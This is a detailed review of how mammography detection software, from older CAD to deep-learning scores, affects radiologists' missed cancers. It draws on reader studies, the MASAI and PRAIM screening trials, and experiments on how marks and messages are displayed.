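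In this study, the absence of a mark was a poor reason to rule out cancer. If all 14 missed cancers were in cases with no marks, then 70% of the unmarked cases were cancers (14 of 20), compared with 65% of the marked ones (26 of 40). Hall lists the readers' limited experience with AI among the study's limitations, so their reliance on the detector did not come from years of use. With ten readers and 14 cancers, the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the older studies.

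### Double reading with a detector

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested whether a second reader catches what the first one misses, using the full Swedish procedure of two readers and a consensus discussion. Three radiologists shared the reading of 758 mammograms, half from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. They read first without AI, then with Lunit's detector six weeks later.

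At a cutoff of 40 out of 100, the detector flagged 261 of the 379 cancers and left 118 (31%) unflagged. Some of the 118 may still have had marks, because the software displayed any region scoring 10 or more. The radiologists recalled 307 cancers without the detector, which must have included at least 46 of the 118.

With the detector, the readers recalled 284 cancers. They caught 16 that they had missed without it but missed 39 that they had caught without it, so sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%, with 71 fewer false recalls. Double reading did not prevent the loss of sensitivity, perhaps because both readers saw the same output.

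The radiologists withdrew 168 suspicions between the sessions and added only six. Ordinary inconsistency would have produced closer numbers of withdrawals and additions. Fifty-seven of the withdrawn suspicions were cancers. Most withdrawals involved cases that the radiologists had rated 3, the middle of the scale.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that mistaken withdrawals were more common for subtle signs, such as asymmetries and distortions, than for calcifications. Their counts, summed here across both reading positions, suggest a different pattern. A mammogram can appear in more than one row.

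| Sign | Suspicious readings | Withdrawn with the detector | Withdrawn and actually cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 215 | 17 | 12 |
| Mass | 518 | 73 | 29 |
| Asymmetry | 166 | 34 | 4 |
| Distortion | 202 | 46 | 10 |

Radiologists more readily withdrew suspicions about asymmetries and distortions, and they were usually right to do so. They seldom withdrew suspicions about calcifications, but when they did, the finding was usually a cancer.

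The team as a whole became better at telling cancers from cancer-free cases, with d′, calculated from the recall figures, rising from 1.33 to 1.75. The criterion c also rose, from −0.22 to 0.20, which means the team needed stronger evidence to recall a woman. As a result, it missed more cancers despite its better discrimination. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues describe this change as a shift towards the detector's own balance of 69% sensitivity and 96% specificity, rather than a general increase in mistakes. They suggest that a programme could use such a shift deliberately to make its readers more consistent.

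The shift would probably be smaller in routine screening. Half the women in this study had cancer, and the radiologists recalled a third of the healthy ones without the detector. The original screening readers had recalled only 2% of the same healthy women, so a detector could not have lowered that rate by much.

### What a higher average can hide

Many reader studies of deep-learning detectors report only overall performance. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) tested the VersaMammo model with six radiologists and found that macro-F1 improved in every experience group. Macro-F1 scores how accurately a reader assigns cases to each BI-RADS category, then averages those scores with equal weight.

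| Radiologists | Macro-F1 without AI | Macro-F1 with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 36.5% | 52.5% |
| Mid-level | 46.1% | 56.4% |
| Senior | 51.1% | 55.0% |

The model alone scored 52.9%, so it must have rated many cases wrongly, and the averages combine those cases with the ones it rated correctly. They also count confusing categories 1 and 2 as an error, along with missing a cancer, although neither category leads to recall. Agreement between the experience groups rose from 0.55 to 0.67, but people who follow the same software will also agree on its mistakes.

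An invented example shows how a real improvement can coexist with a serious loss. Suppose a detector marks 80 of 100 cancers:

| Cancers | Found without the detector | Found with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 80 marked | 60 | 72 |
| 20 unmarked | 12 | 6 |
| All 100 | 72 | 78 |

Overall sensitivity rises by six points, but the reader misses half of the unmarked cancers they used to find. A screening programme might reasonably accept that trade. But if the researchers publish only the overall figure, nobody else will know about the loss or try to reduce it.

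The order of reading can also hide the effect of a wrong or silent detector. Watanabe, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, tested a detector from CureMetrix, which funded the study. Seven radiologists read 90 mammograms with cancers that earlier readers, using the ImageChecker, had missed. They decided whether to recall each patient before they saw the detector's marks, and could then change their decision. Average sensitivity rose from 51% to 62%.

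The radiologists could drop suspicions, but the gain of about ten cancers per reader equals the number they added, so on balance they dropped none. This is reassuring about what happens after the marks appear, but like Cole's study, it cannot show whether expecting the marks had already weakened the unaided search. The radiologists also ignored about 17 correctly marked cancers each, nearly two-thirds of the marked cancers they had first overlooked. Even with better software, they still dismissed correct marks, as Nishikawa had found with older CAD.

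### Fewer unmarked cancers and more trust in a missing mark

A better detector leaves fewer cancers unmarked, but readers may be more likely to miss each one because they have more reason to trust the absence of a mark. If a detector halves the number of unmarked cancers and readers become twice as likely to miss each one, they will miss as many unmarked cancers as before.

In the Japanese test, the detector left 21.3% of cancers and 89.8% of cancer-free breasts unflagged, so a missing flag had a likelihood ratio of 0.24. In the British trial, the ImageChecker placed no marks anywhere in about 7.5% of the cancer cases and 21.3% of the others, a ratio of about 0.35. Most of the cancers it left unmarked were in cases with marks elsewhere. The likelihood ratio for positive output improved much more, from about 1.2 for any ImageChecker mark to 7.7 for a flag in the Japanese test.

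Most cases now also have no marks. If the Japanese figures applied to whole cases, a reader who screened 5,000 women, 30 of them with cancer, would see about 4,470 cases without a mark. About six of those women, or one in 700, would have cancer.

It is less certain whether this makes readers miss a larger share of unmarked cancers. In the experiments by Zheng and Poller, radiologists missed more unmarked abnormalities when the marking was poor, the opposite of what we would expect if greater trust in the marks caused the misses. Those radiologists had many false marks to distract them, and a modern detector removes much of that distraction. Better accuracy could therefore reduce misses by distracting readers less, but increase them by making readers trust the marks more.

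The evidence for growing trust is mostly indirect. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists sometimes changed their confidence but not their rating, mainly, they said, because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Paola Clauser, in an editorial that Hall quotes, worries that experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice if an update to the software or the mammography machine worsened its performance. Readers in Alberdi's 60-case study faced a similar change without warning, and some did not notice.

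If readers lost the 32 percentage points that Taib found on the 21% of cancers that the Japanese detector left unflagged, they would miss almost seven more of every 100 cancers. They would have to gain nearly nine points on the flagged cancers to make up for that. Readers in the British trial gained 1.6 points on marked cancers, though marks that are usually right should persuade more readers. The 32 points may also overstate the loss in practice, for the reasons given above.

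Lowering the threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked but add more marks. Taib's readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers want manufacturers to reduce missed cancers without adding marks, which requires a better algorithm rather than a lower threshold.

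## What happened when the software entered screening programmes

In most of the reader studies, a quarter or more of the women had cancer, and no patient's care depended on the readers' answers. Screening programmes provide evidence from ordinary work, where cancer is rare and each decision affects a patient. But researchers usually cannot compare readings of the same cancer with and without the software, because a programme normally screens each woman only one way.

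Screening programmes have to wait to learn which cancers their readers missed. The detection rate, which is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, can rise even if readers miss more of the cancers the software leaves unmarked. A programme that adopts the software therefore also needs to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due.

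Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of misses. Some could not have been seen on the mammogram, while a missed cancer that grows slowly may cause no symptoms before the next screen, where detecting it counts as a success. Interval cancer rates are therefore most useful for comparing groups of similar women, and the groups have to be very large because interval cancers are rare.

### Older CAD in American practice

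The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network of US mammography registries, links screening records to cancer registries, so its researchers can find out which women developed cancer after a negative mammogram. They compared screening with and without CAD in three studies.

The first, published in 2007, covered 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using the ImageChecker during those years.

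| Seven facilities | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Recalls per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

With CAD, specificity fell significantly, and radiologists recalled about 31 more women per 1,000 mammograms while detecting almost the same number of cancers. The apparent rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant. Only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer, so the true sensitivity with CAD could plausibly have been anywhere from 77% to 89%.

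Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts that often appears as calcifications, also rose from 28% to 37% of detected cancers. Detection of invasive cancers, which have spread into the surrounding tissue, fell from 2.98 to 2.63 per 1,000, which could easily be chance. Readers may have found more calcifications, which CAD marks reliably, and missed more masses, which it marks less reliably, but the numbers are too small to tell.

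The second study, from 2011, covered 1.6 million mammograms, far more than the first, and found a much smaller change. Specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change. As in the British trial, gains and losses could have cancelled out in the average.

The third study, published in 2015, used 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms.

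| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 mammograms | 0.76 | 0.62 |

None of these differences was significant. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with the software does not explain the lack of benefit.

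#### Radiologists who worked both ways

The result most relevant to missing marks comes from the 107 radiologists in the 2015 study who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. After adjustment for differences between the women, the odds ratio for detecting a cancer with CAD compared with without it was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

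Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A sensitivity of 89.6% corresponds to odds of about 8.6 to 1, and one of 83.3% to odds of about 5 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.53 means that the odds of recalling a cancer were about half as high with CAD, not that the radiologists found half as many cancers.

This result could arise if radiologists using CAD missed more of the cancers it left unmarked. The analysis compared the same radiologists with and without CAD, so the result cannot be explained by weaker radiologists using CAD. Their specificity was slightly higher with CAD (90.7% versus 89.6%), but the difference was not significant. Taplin's study had the same pattern, as one would expect if readers find a missing mark reassuring.

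However, the researchers did not report which cancers the software had marked, so the analysis cannot show where the loss occurred. The radiologists used CAD at some workplaces and not at others, and the women at those places may have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture. The result also depends on few cancers. The 107 radiologists read about 46,000 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 225 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate. They missed roughly two dozen of these. The confidence interval ends at 0.97, so a few more misses without CAD could have made the difference non-significant. The researchers advised caution because the finding came from a subgroup.

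### One reader with CAD in place of two

British programmes already used double reading, so CADET II, a British trial of 31,057 women published in 2008, tested whether CAD could replace one of the two readers. For most of the women, two people read the mammogram without CAD, and another person read it alone with CAD. Double reading detected 199 of 227 cancers (87.7%). The single reader with CAD detected 198 (87.2%) and recalled more women (3.9% compared with 3.4%).

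The two methods found almost equal numbers of cancers, but not all the same ones. At least one method had detected each of the 227 cancers, so double reading must have found 29 that the single reader missed, and the single reader must have found 28 that double reading missed. The software may have left some of the 29 unmarked, and the reader may have dismissed correct marks on others, as single readers did with 16 cancers in the study described earlier.

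CADET II is good evidence that one reader with CAD could match two readers on the number of cancers detected. It is much weaker evidence of how the marks affected the reader, because nobody in the trial read alone without CAD. CAD helped a great deal if one unaided reader would have found 180 of the cancers, but made no net difference if that reader would have found 198. The trial did not count cancers that both methods missed against either method.

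### Fewer readers or too much trust

Some programmes use a deep-learning system's overall score to decide how many people read a case. A low score can lead to a missed cancer in two ways. The programme may assign one reader instead of two, which removes a second chance to find the cancer even if nobody trusts the software. Or a reader who sees the low score may search less carefully or dismiss a suspicious finding, which can happen even when two people read the case.

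Three large European studies of deep-learning systems differ in which of these losses they allowed.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, used Lunit's detector, according to AuntMinnie. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists were blinded to the AI results. Cases that the software scored above a threshold went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had found them suspicious.

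*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose case by case whether to use an AI viewer. The viewer tagged cases "normal" if the software rated them highly unsuspicious.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each case, and the radiologists could see the score.

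| Study | Readers without the software | Readers with it | Could readers see that the software found nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADET II | Two | One | Yes |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Two | One, plus the AI | Not while reading |
| PRAIM | Two | Two | Yes, in the AI viewer |
| MASAI | Two | One or two, depending on the score | Yes |

ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to isolating the effect of removing a reader. It mainly compared two radiologists with one radiologist plus the AI. According to Eisemann and colleagues, the radiologist and the AI together detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. The gain in detection was small, at 11 cancers. The radiologists had not seen the AI's scores when they read the mammograms, so a low score couldn't have made them search less. But Hernström and colleagues note that radiologists did have the AI information at the consensus discussion,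 so a low score could still have led them to dismiss a colleague's suspicion.

PRAIM comes closest to isolating the effect of radiologists' trust in the AI, since both groups had two readers. Its weakness is that the radiologists chose which cases to read with AI. MASAI assigned women to AI support at random, but when the score was below 10, one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two, and that radiologist knew the score. MASAI can therefore measure the combined effect of these two changes much more reliably than PRAIM could, but it cannot separate their effects.

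### What MASAI found

The MASAI trial used Transpara, software that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 and is set so that about a tenth of mammograms receive each score. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software marked suspicious places only on mammograms scored 8 or more. Radiologists were told to turn on the marks at the end of their reading, but they could see the score from the start, in their list of cases and beside the images.

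The score was meant to influence the radiologists, an effect Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Cancer is very rare among low-scoring women, so knowing the score should make a radiologist less likely to recall one of them because of a harmless shadow. When a woman has a high score, the radiologist should be less willing to dismiss a doubtful finding. The screening programme deliberately encourages the same reasoning described earlier for missing marks, with the same risk for the few low-scoring women who do have cancer.

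Radiologists in the trial were instructed to recall women whose software scores were in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported interval cancer rates in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. They counted cancers diagnosed between two screens or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support (82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 with ordinary double reading (93 cancers).

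| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The radiologists detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. The increase was larger than the 20% found among the first 80,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the software and may have come to trust it more as they saw cases it flagged confirmed as cancer. More trust in high scores would increase detection further, but the radiologists may also have become more reassured by low scores.

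The trial met its main aim of showing that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. There were 75 invasive interval cancers with AI support and 89 without it, and 38 and 48 respectively that were larger than 20 mm. Both differences favour AI support, but Gommers and colleagues only describe them and do not claim that they are more than chance.

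#### Why sensitivity rose more than interval cancers fell

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, a significant difference. The counts in the table give the same figures if one divides the detected cancers by the detected and interval cancers together:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

About two-thirds of the increase in sensitivity comes from the additional detections and the rest from the smaller number of interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

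Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer, yet the AI group had 65 more recorded cancers, 420 compared with 355. Some women in the other group probably had similar cancers that were still undetected when follow-up ended. Other cancers in the AI group may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm if left alone. The software may therefore have found many cancers early without preventing many interval cancers. Results from the next screening round should help show whether these early detections reduce advanced cancer.

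The increase in detection also did not extend to every type of cancer. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI support and 40 without it. These cancers often look subtle on a mammogram and are more likely than the most common type to become interval cancers. Low AI scores could explain the difference, but Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that does not support this, and the numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

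### Cancers with a low score

A direct test of whether trusting the software leads readers to miss cancers would compare readers who could see a low score with readers who could not. PRAIM allows a rough version of this comparison, because the software rated every mammogram in both groups but showed its full output only in the AI viewer.

The software tagged 56.7% of the mammograms as normal. It also had what its makers call a safety net, an alert that appeared when a radiologist judged a case unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area. Radiologists saw it in 2,233 cases and changed their assessment in 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

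After adjusting for differences in how radiologists used the viewer, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that AI support raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls stayed about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

The claim that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed probably overstates the gain. Every case had another reader, who might have found some of them. Radiologists who know that an alert may follow might also search less carefully at first, as the volunteers did in Du-Crow's experiment.

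The overall figures combine women the software had tagged as normal with all the others. The next table separates the two groups, using the study's unadjusted counts.

| Software's rating | Cancers detected, AI group | Cancers detected, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 20 of 154,891 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 of 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000) |
| Not tagged normal | 1,659 of 105,848 (15.7 per 1,000) | 1,177 of 93,915 (12.5 per 1,000) |

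Radiologists in the AI group detected cancer about 25% more often than those in the control group among women whose mammograms the software did not tag as normal, and about 45% less often among women whose mammograms it did. Both differences are in the direction expected from the reader studies.

If radiologists in the AI group had found cancers at the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 among the women tagged normal instead of 20. The difference of 16 is about one cancer for every 10,000 women with the tag. Chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in 20, so the evidence for a loss is only suggestive.

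#### Reasons to doubt the difference

Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, which may have affected how many cancers each group contained. Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists read the normal-tagged cases in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI viewer lacked some tools for examining suspicious cases, such as one that enlarges all four images at once. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a normal-tagged case might have switched viewers to examine it, and if the other reader did not use AI either, the case would have joined the control group. A handful of cancers moved this way would account for much of the difference between the groups.

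The comparison could also understate the effect of the normal tag. Radiologists could see the tag in the list of cases before they chose a viewer, so some readers in the control group had seen it too.

The recall figures do not show whether the tag reassured radiologists. Reassurance would probably have lowered recall among tagged women, but radiologists in the AI group recalled 12.3 per 1,000 of them, compared with 10.8 in the control group. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled more of the untagged women, 92 per 1,000 compared with 70, perhaps because radiologists who recall many women used AI more often. Because the difference was larger among untagged women, the tag could still have had a reassuring effect.

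Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on cases tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on cases that had neither a tag nor an alert. Reading times for the control group are not available, so there is no way to tell how much of this difference came from radiologists trusting the tag and how much from the cases being easier.

PRAIM's 2025 results do not include interval cancers, which Eisemann and colleagues expected to require two to three years of follow-up. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from the German programme in which screening detected about 70% of cancers. At that rate, roughly 600 to 700 women in PRAIM's AI group would have an interval cancer. Comparing the share of these women whose mammograms were tagged normal with the share in the control group would provide much better evidence than the 20 and 25 cancers above.

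#### Low scores in Sweden and Norway

An early analysis of the first 80,000 women in MASAI counted the cancers that radiologists detected at each score.

| AI score | Women | Cancers detected | Readers | Marks available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | One | No |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | One | Yes |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | Two | Yes |

Radiologists found about one cancer per 5,000 mammograms that the software scored from 1 to 7. The table cannot show how many more they would have found with a second reader or without seeing the score, because nobody ran the software on the other group's mammograms during the trial.

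*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* applied the version of Transpara used in MASAI to mammograms from the Norwegian programme, which allows a rough comparison. Of the cancers detected at screening, 12.9% scored below 10 in the Norwegian data, compared with 14.8% (36 of 244) in MASAI's early analysis. If low scores had caused the Swedish radiologists to miss a large proportion of the low-scoring cancers, the share in MASAI should have been clearly lower than in Norway.

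This is weak reassurance, because the two countries' programmes differ and 30 of the 36 cancers had scores of 8 or 9, for which radiologists saw marks. The other six came from cases in which the software marked nothing, and six is too few to show whether radiologists had missed a similar number.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives a better idea of how much a programme could lose. It covers 949 cancers that two independent readers had detected and 305 interval cancers. An AI system gave a score of 10 to 92.7% of the detected cancers and 40.0% of the interval cancers.

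| Cancers in Norway | Score of 10 | Score below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected by two readers | 880 | 69 | 949 |
| Interval cancers | 122 | 183 | 305 |

A programme could miss the 69 cancers in the upper right if it shows readers low scores or gives low-scoring cases only one reader. Losing all of them would have reduced the number of cancers the readers found by about 7%. The 122 in the lower left are possible gains, because both readers had passed them and the AI rated them as highly suspicious. Not all of these would be found, since the software may have marked the wrong place, some of the cancers may not yet have been visible, and readers sometimes dismiss correct marks. Even so, the possible gains outnumber the possible losses by almost two to one.

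A software update can reduce the possible loss without increasing the possible gain. In the comparison of Transpara versions, a newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the detected cancers, up from 87.1%, which halved the share at risk. It gave the same score to 44.5% of interval cancers, almost unchanged from 45.0%.

### What higher detection settles

The case for AI support rests on the net result. In the formula given earlier, the loss on each unmarked cancer counts in proportion to how many cancers the software leaves unmarked, and these studies suggest that modern software leaves few that readers would have found. MASAI's 76 additional cancers are a net figure, already reduced by any cancers that radiologists missed because of low scores. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a similar change in a non-randomised comparison from Denmark, where detection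 rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI-assisted reading while the share of healthy women recalled fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

MASAI provides strong evidence for programmes deciding whether to adopt a similar system, because the women were randomly assigned, the radiologists were doing their normal work, and the interval cancer rate did not rise. None of the studies of older CAD produced such a result.

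Some women could be worse off despite a higher total. Suppose 55% of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control group would have scored below 10, as in Norway, giving 51 low-scoring and 42 high-scoring cancers. If AI support prevented 20 of the high-scoring interval cancers but caused nine extra low-scoring ones (both numbers are invented), the total would be 82, as the trial found. Nine women would have had interval cancers that ordinary double reading would have caught at screening, but the overall rate would not show this.

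The low-score counts limit how large such a loss could be, which makes the net benefit in MASAI easier to believe, but they do not rule it out. A programme could reduce the loss if it knew whether the cause was the missing reader or the visible score. Adding a second reader to low-scoring cases would undo much of the reduction in reading work, but hiding the score until the reader has decided would preserve it.

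In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, told Allegretto that her team plans to compare the groups score by score. The researchers are running the software on the control group's mammograms to test whether AI support reduces false alarms at low scores and missed cancers at high ones. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in hindsight. The same data could show whether radiologists with AI support missed more low-scoring cancers than those in the control group. But the AI group's low-scoring cases had both a single reader and a visible score, so the comparison could not show which of the two caused any difference.

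To separate the effect of seeing a low score from the effect of the number of readers, a trial would have to keep the number of readers the same and randomly show or hide the low scores. If readers detected 0.23 cancers per 1,000 low-scoring women without the score and half as many with it, the trial would need about 200,000 low-scoring women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas MASAI's entire AI group had 53,043 women.

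## Ways of showing marks that were tested to reduce missed cancers

A screening programme can change how software shows its findings without changing the algorithm. It can delay the marks, grade them, move them off the image or hide them until the reader asks. It can also warn readers about the software's errors. Psychologists have tried most of these changes on untrained volunteers, and a few studies have used professional readers. A new display could prevent misses by getting readers to act on more correct marks, or by making them less reassured by the absence of a mark. Many of the experiments measured only the combined effect of the two.

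### Marks that appear after a first answer

An experiment at the University of Warwick, published in 2022, tested whether people miss fewer cancers if they search before seeing the marks. Twenty untrained volunteers looked for cancers that the researcher had pasted onto normal mammograms. The mark was a red box. In one session, the box appeared with the image. In the other, the volunteers first searched the image without a box and gave an answer. They then saw the image again with any box and could change their answer.

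Each session had 1,000 images, 100 of them with a cancer. As in the 2017 experiments by Kunar and colleagues, the box could be on the cancer, elsewhere or absent.

Volunteers missed 21% of the cancers when they answered before seeing the box and 29% when the box appeared at once, and false alarms did not differ significantly. The improvement came mainly from images with a misplaced box. For cancers on images with no box, the difference was not significant. However, delaying the box increased misses of correctly marked cancers from 6% to 11%. People who have already decided that an image is clear may be less willing to change their minds when a box appears.

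People may have scored higher on images with a misplaced box without finding more cancers. They only had to say whether a cancer was present, so anyone who changed their answer to yes because of the box got credit for a detection. Their second answers took about half a second, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, which left little time to search again.

Modern detectors leave most cases unmarked, so the result for images with no box is the most relevant to them, and it shows no clear benefit. Because the experiment had no session without CAD, it also cannot show whether expecting the boxes weakened the first search, an effect found in the earlier eye-tracking experiment on second-look reading.

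In a companion experiment, 20 volunteers could choose after each answer whether to see the software's output. Optional marks cannot correct a mistake if the reader feels sure of the answer and does not look at them. The volunteers chose to see the output for only 34% of the images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. This design led to more misses than boxes that appeared automatically (32% instead of 26%) but fewer false alarms (17% instead of 30%).

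The closest evidence for radiologists is the Milan experiment with altered AI ratings, in which recording their own rating first did little to protect them.

### A written message in place of a mark

A box on a mammogram draws attention and can cover tissue. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, avoided both problems by putting a written message beside the image. In four experiments, 152 untrained students each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The simulated software detected 20 of the 30 cancers and raised false alarms on 90 of the 270 other images. Only the messages differed between experiments.

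| Experiment | Message when the software suspected cancer | Message when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People still relied on the software when the mark was taken off the image. Across the four experiments, participants missed more of the cancers that the software had missed than of those it had detected. This gap was larger, and participants missed more cancers overall, in the two experiments where every image carried a message. Participants missed the fewest cancers with the first design, which showed a definite message only on suspicious images. False alarms did not differ significantly between the designs.

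"Cancer Absent" gave participants no more information than the blank space did in the first experiment. In both experiments, the software had found nothing in 190 images, ten of which (5.3%) contained a cancer. The additional misses therefore probably came from stating the result in words. This matters for deep-learning systems that label a case "normal" or give it a low score, as the software in the German and Swedish screening studies did. A programme could test whether readers miss fewer cancers when the display leaves such cases blank.

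In the second experiment, participants missed more cancers when the message said "Cancer Likely" than when there was no message. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result, which makes the contrast between the two kinds of display look larger. Each participant saw only ten cancers that the software had missed. No participant read mammograms without CAD, so the experiments cannot show whether even the best design was better than no software.

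### Warnings about the software

The same laboratory tested warnings in three experiments published in 2023, each with 40 untrained volunteers. Half of each group read a warning about the boxes before they started, and the other half read about the boxes' benefits. A mild warning that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly made no significant difference.

The researchers then used a much stronger warning. They told one group that the boxes were often wrong and to ignore them, and told the other group that the boxes were accurate and to use them. The effect depended on how common the cancers were.

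| Outcome, strong warning compared with praise | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, box on the cancer | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Misses, box only elsewhere | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Misses, no box | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| False alarms, misplaced box | Fewer | Fewer |

The strong warning never clearly helped people find cancers on images with no box. It was mainly about misplaced boxes and gave people little reason to distrust an image without one. Its effect on misses also disappeared when cancers became rarer, although the lower rate, 10%, is still far higher than in screening.

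Every participant read either a warning or praise, so the experiments cannot show whether the warning helped or the praise did harm. Telling readers to ignore the marks would defeat the purpose of buying the software. Taplin's proposal to train radiologists on the kinds of cancer that CAD tends to miss is more practical, but these experiments did not test it.

The mild-warning experiment also gives some evidence that boxes affect judgement. Participants who reported a mass had to classify it as cancerous or benign. They more often called a cancer benign when the box was somewhere else, and a general warning did not prevent this.

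### Marks that show how suspicious a spot is

An all-or-nothing mark looks the same whether the software's score is just above the threshold or close to the maximum. Graded marks use colour, size or a number to show the score.

Researchers compared all-or-nothing marks with graded marks in experiments published in 2016. Volunteers saw six clusters of coloured dots, chose the one most likely to be the target and rated how sure they were. The all-or-nothing display ringed only clusters that scored above a threshold. These included 90% of targets and 10% of the other clusters. The graded display ringed every cluster, using a stronger colour for a higher score.

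In the first experiment, with about 15 people, graded marks gave a significantly higher area under the curve (AUC). The advantage was weaker in a second experiment with 12 people, where graded marks were significantly better than a version that marked many clusters but not clearly better than one that marked fewer. With either kind of mark, people still missed more targets when targets were rare.

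The third experiment tested where the advantage came from by including a display that graded only the clusters above the threshold and left the rest unmarked. This display did significantly better than all-or-nothing marks and almost as well as grading every cluster. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from separating strong marks from weak ones, which can help readers dismiss false marks but doesn't help them find a cancer below the threshold.

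These results probably overstate the value of graded marks in mammography. The simulated software used evidence unrelated to what people could see in the dots, whereas real software tends to miss the same cancers as readers. Each display also had only six clusters, so there was very little to search. The researchers did not report misses on unmarked targets separately.

#### Large and small marks in screening

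Gilbert and colleagues looked at how their eight readers responded to the size of the ImageChecker's marks, which reflected its scores. The table shows how often the readers recalled women, by the size of the largest mark. For women with cancer, it counts only marks on the cancer.

| Type of mark | Recalled, small mark | Recalled, large mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, woman with cancer | 17 of 24 (71%) | 49 of 52 (94%) |
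| Calcification, woman with cancer | 11 of 14 (79%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Mass, woman without cancer | 14 of 275 (5%) | 19 of 197 (10%) |
| Calcification, woman without cancer | 2 of 72 (3%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

Readers were more likely to recall a woman if her mammogram had a large mark, except when the mark was for calcifications that were cancer. But the software gives higher scores, and so larger marks, to more obvious abnormalities, which readers would also recall more often without the software. Because the sizes weren't assigned at random, the table cannot show how much size itself influenced readers. If it did, small marks may have led them to dismiss some cancers. Low scores from a deep-learning detector may have had the same effect on the readers in Taib's study.

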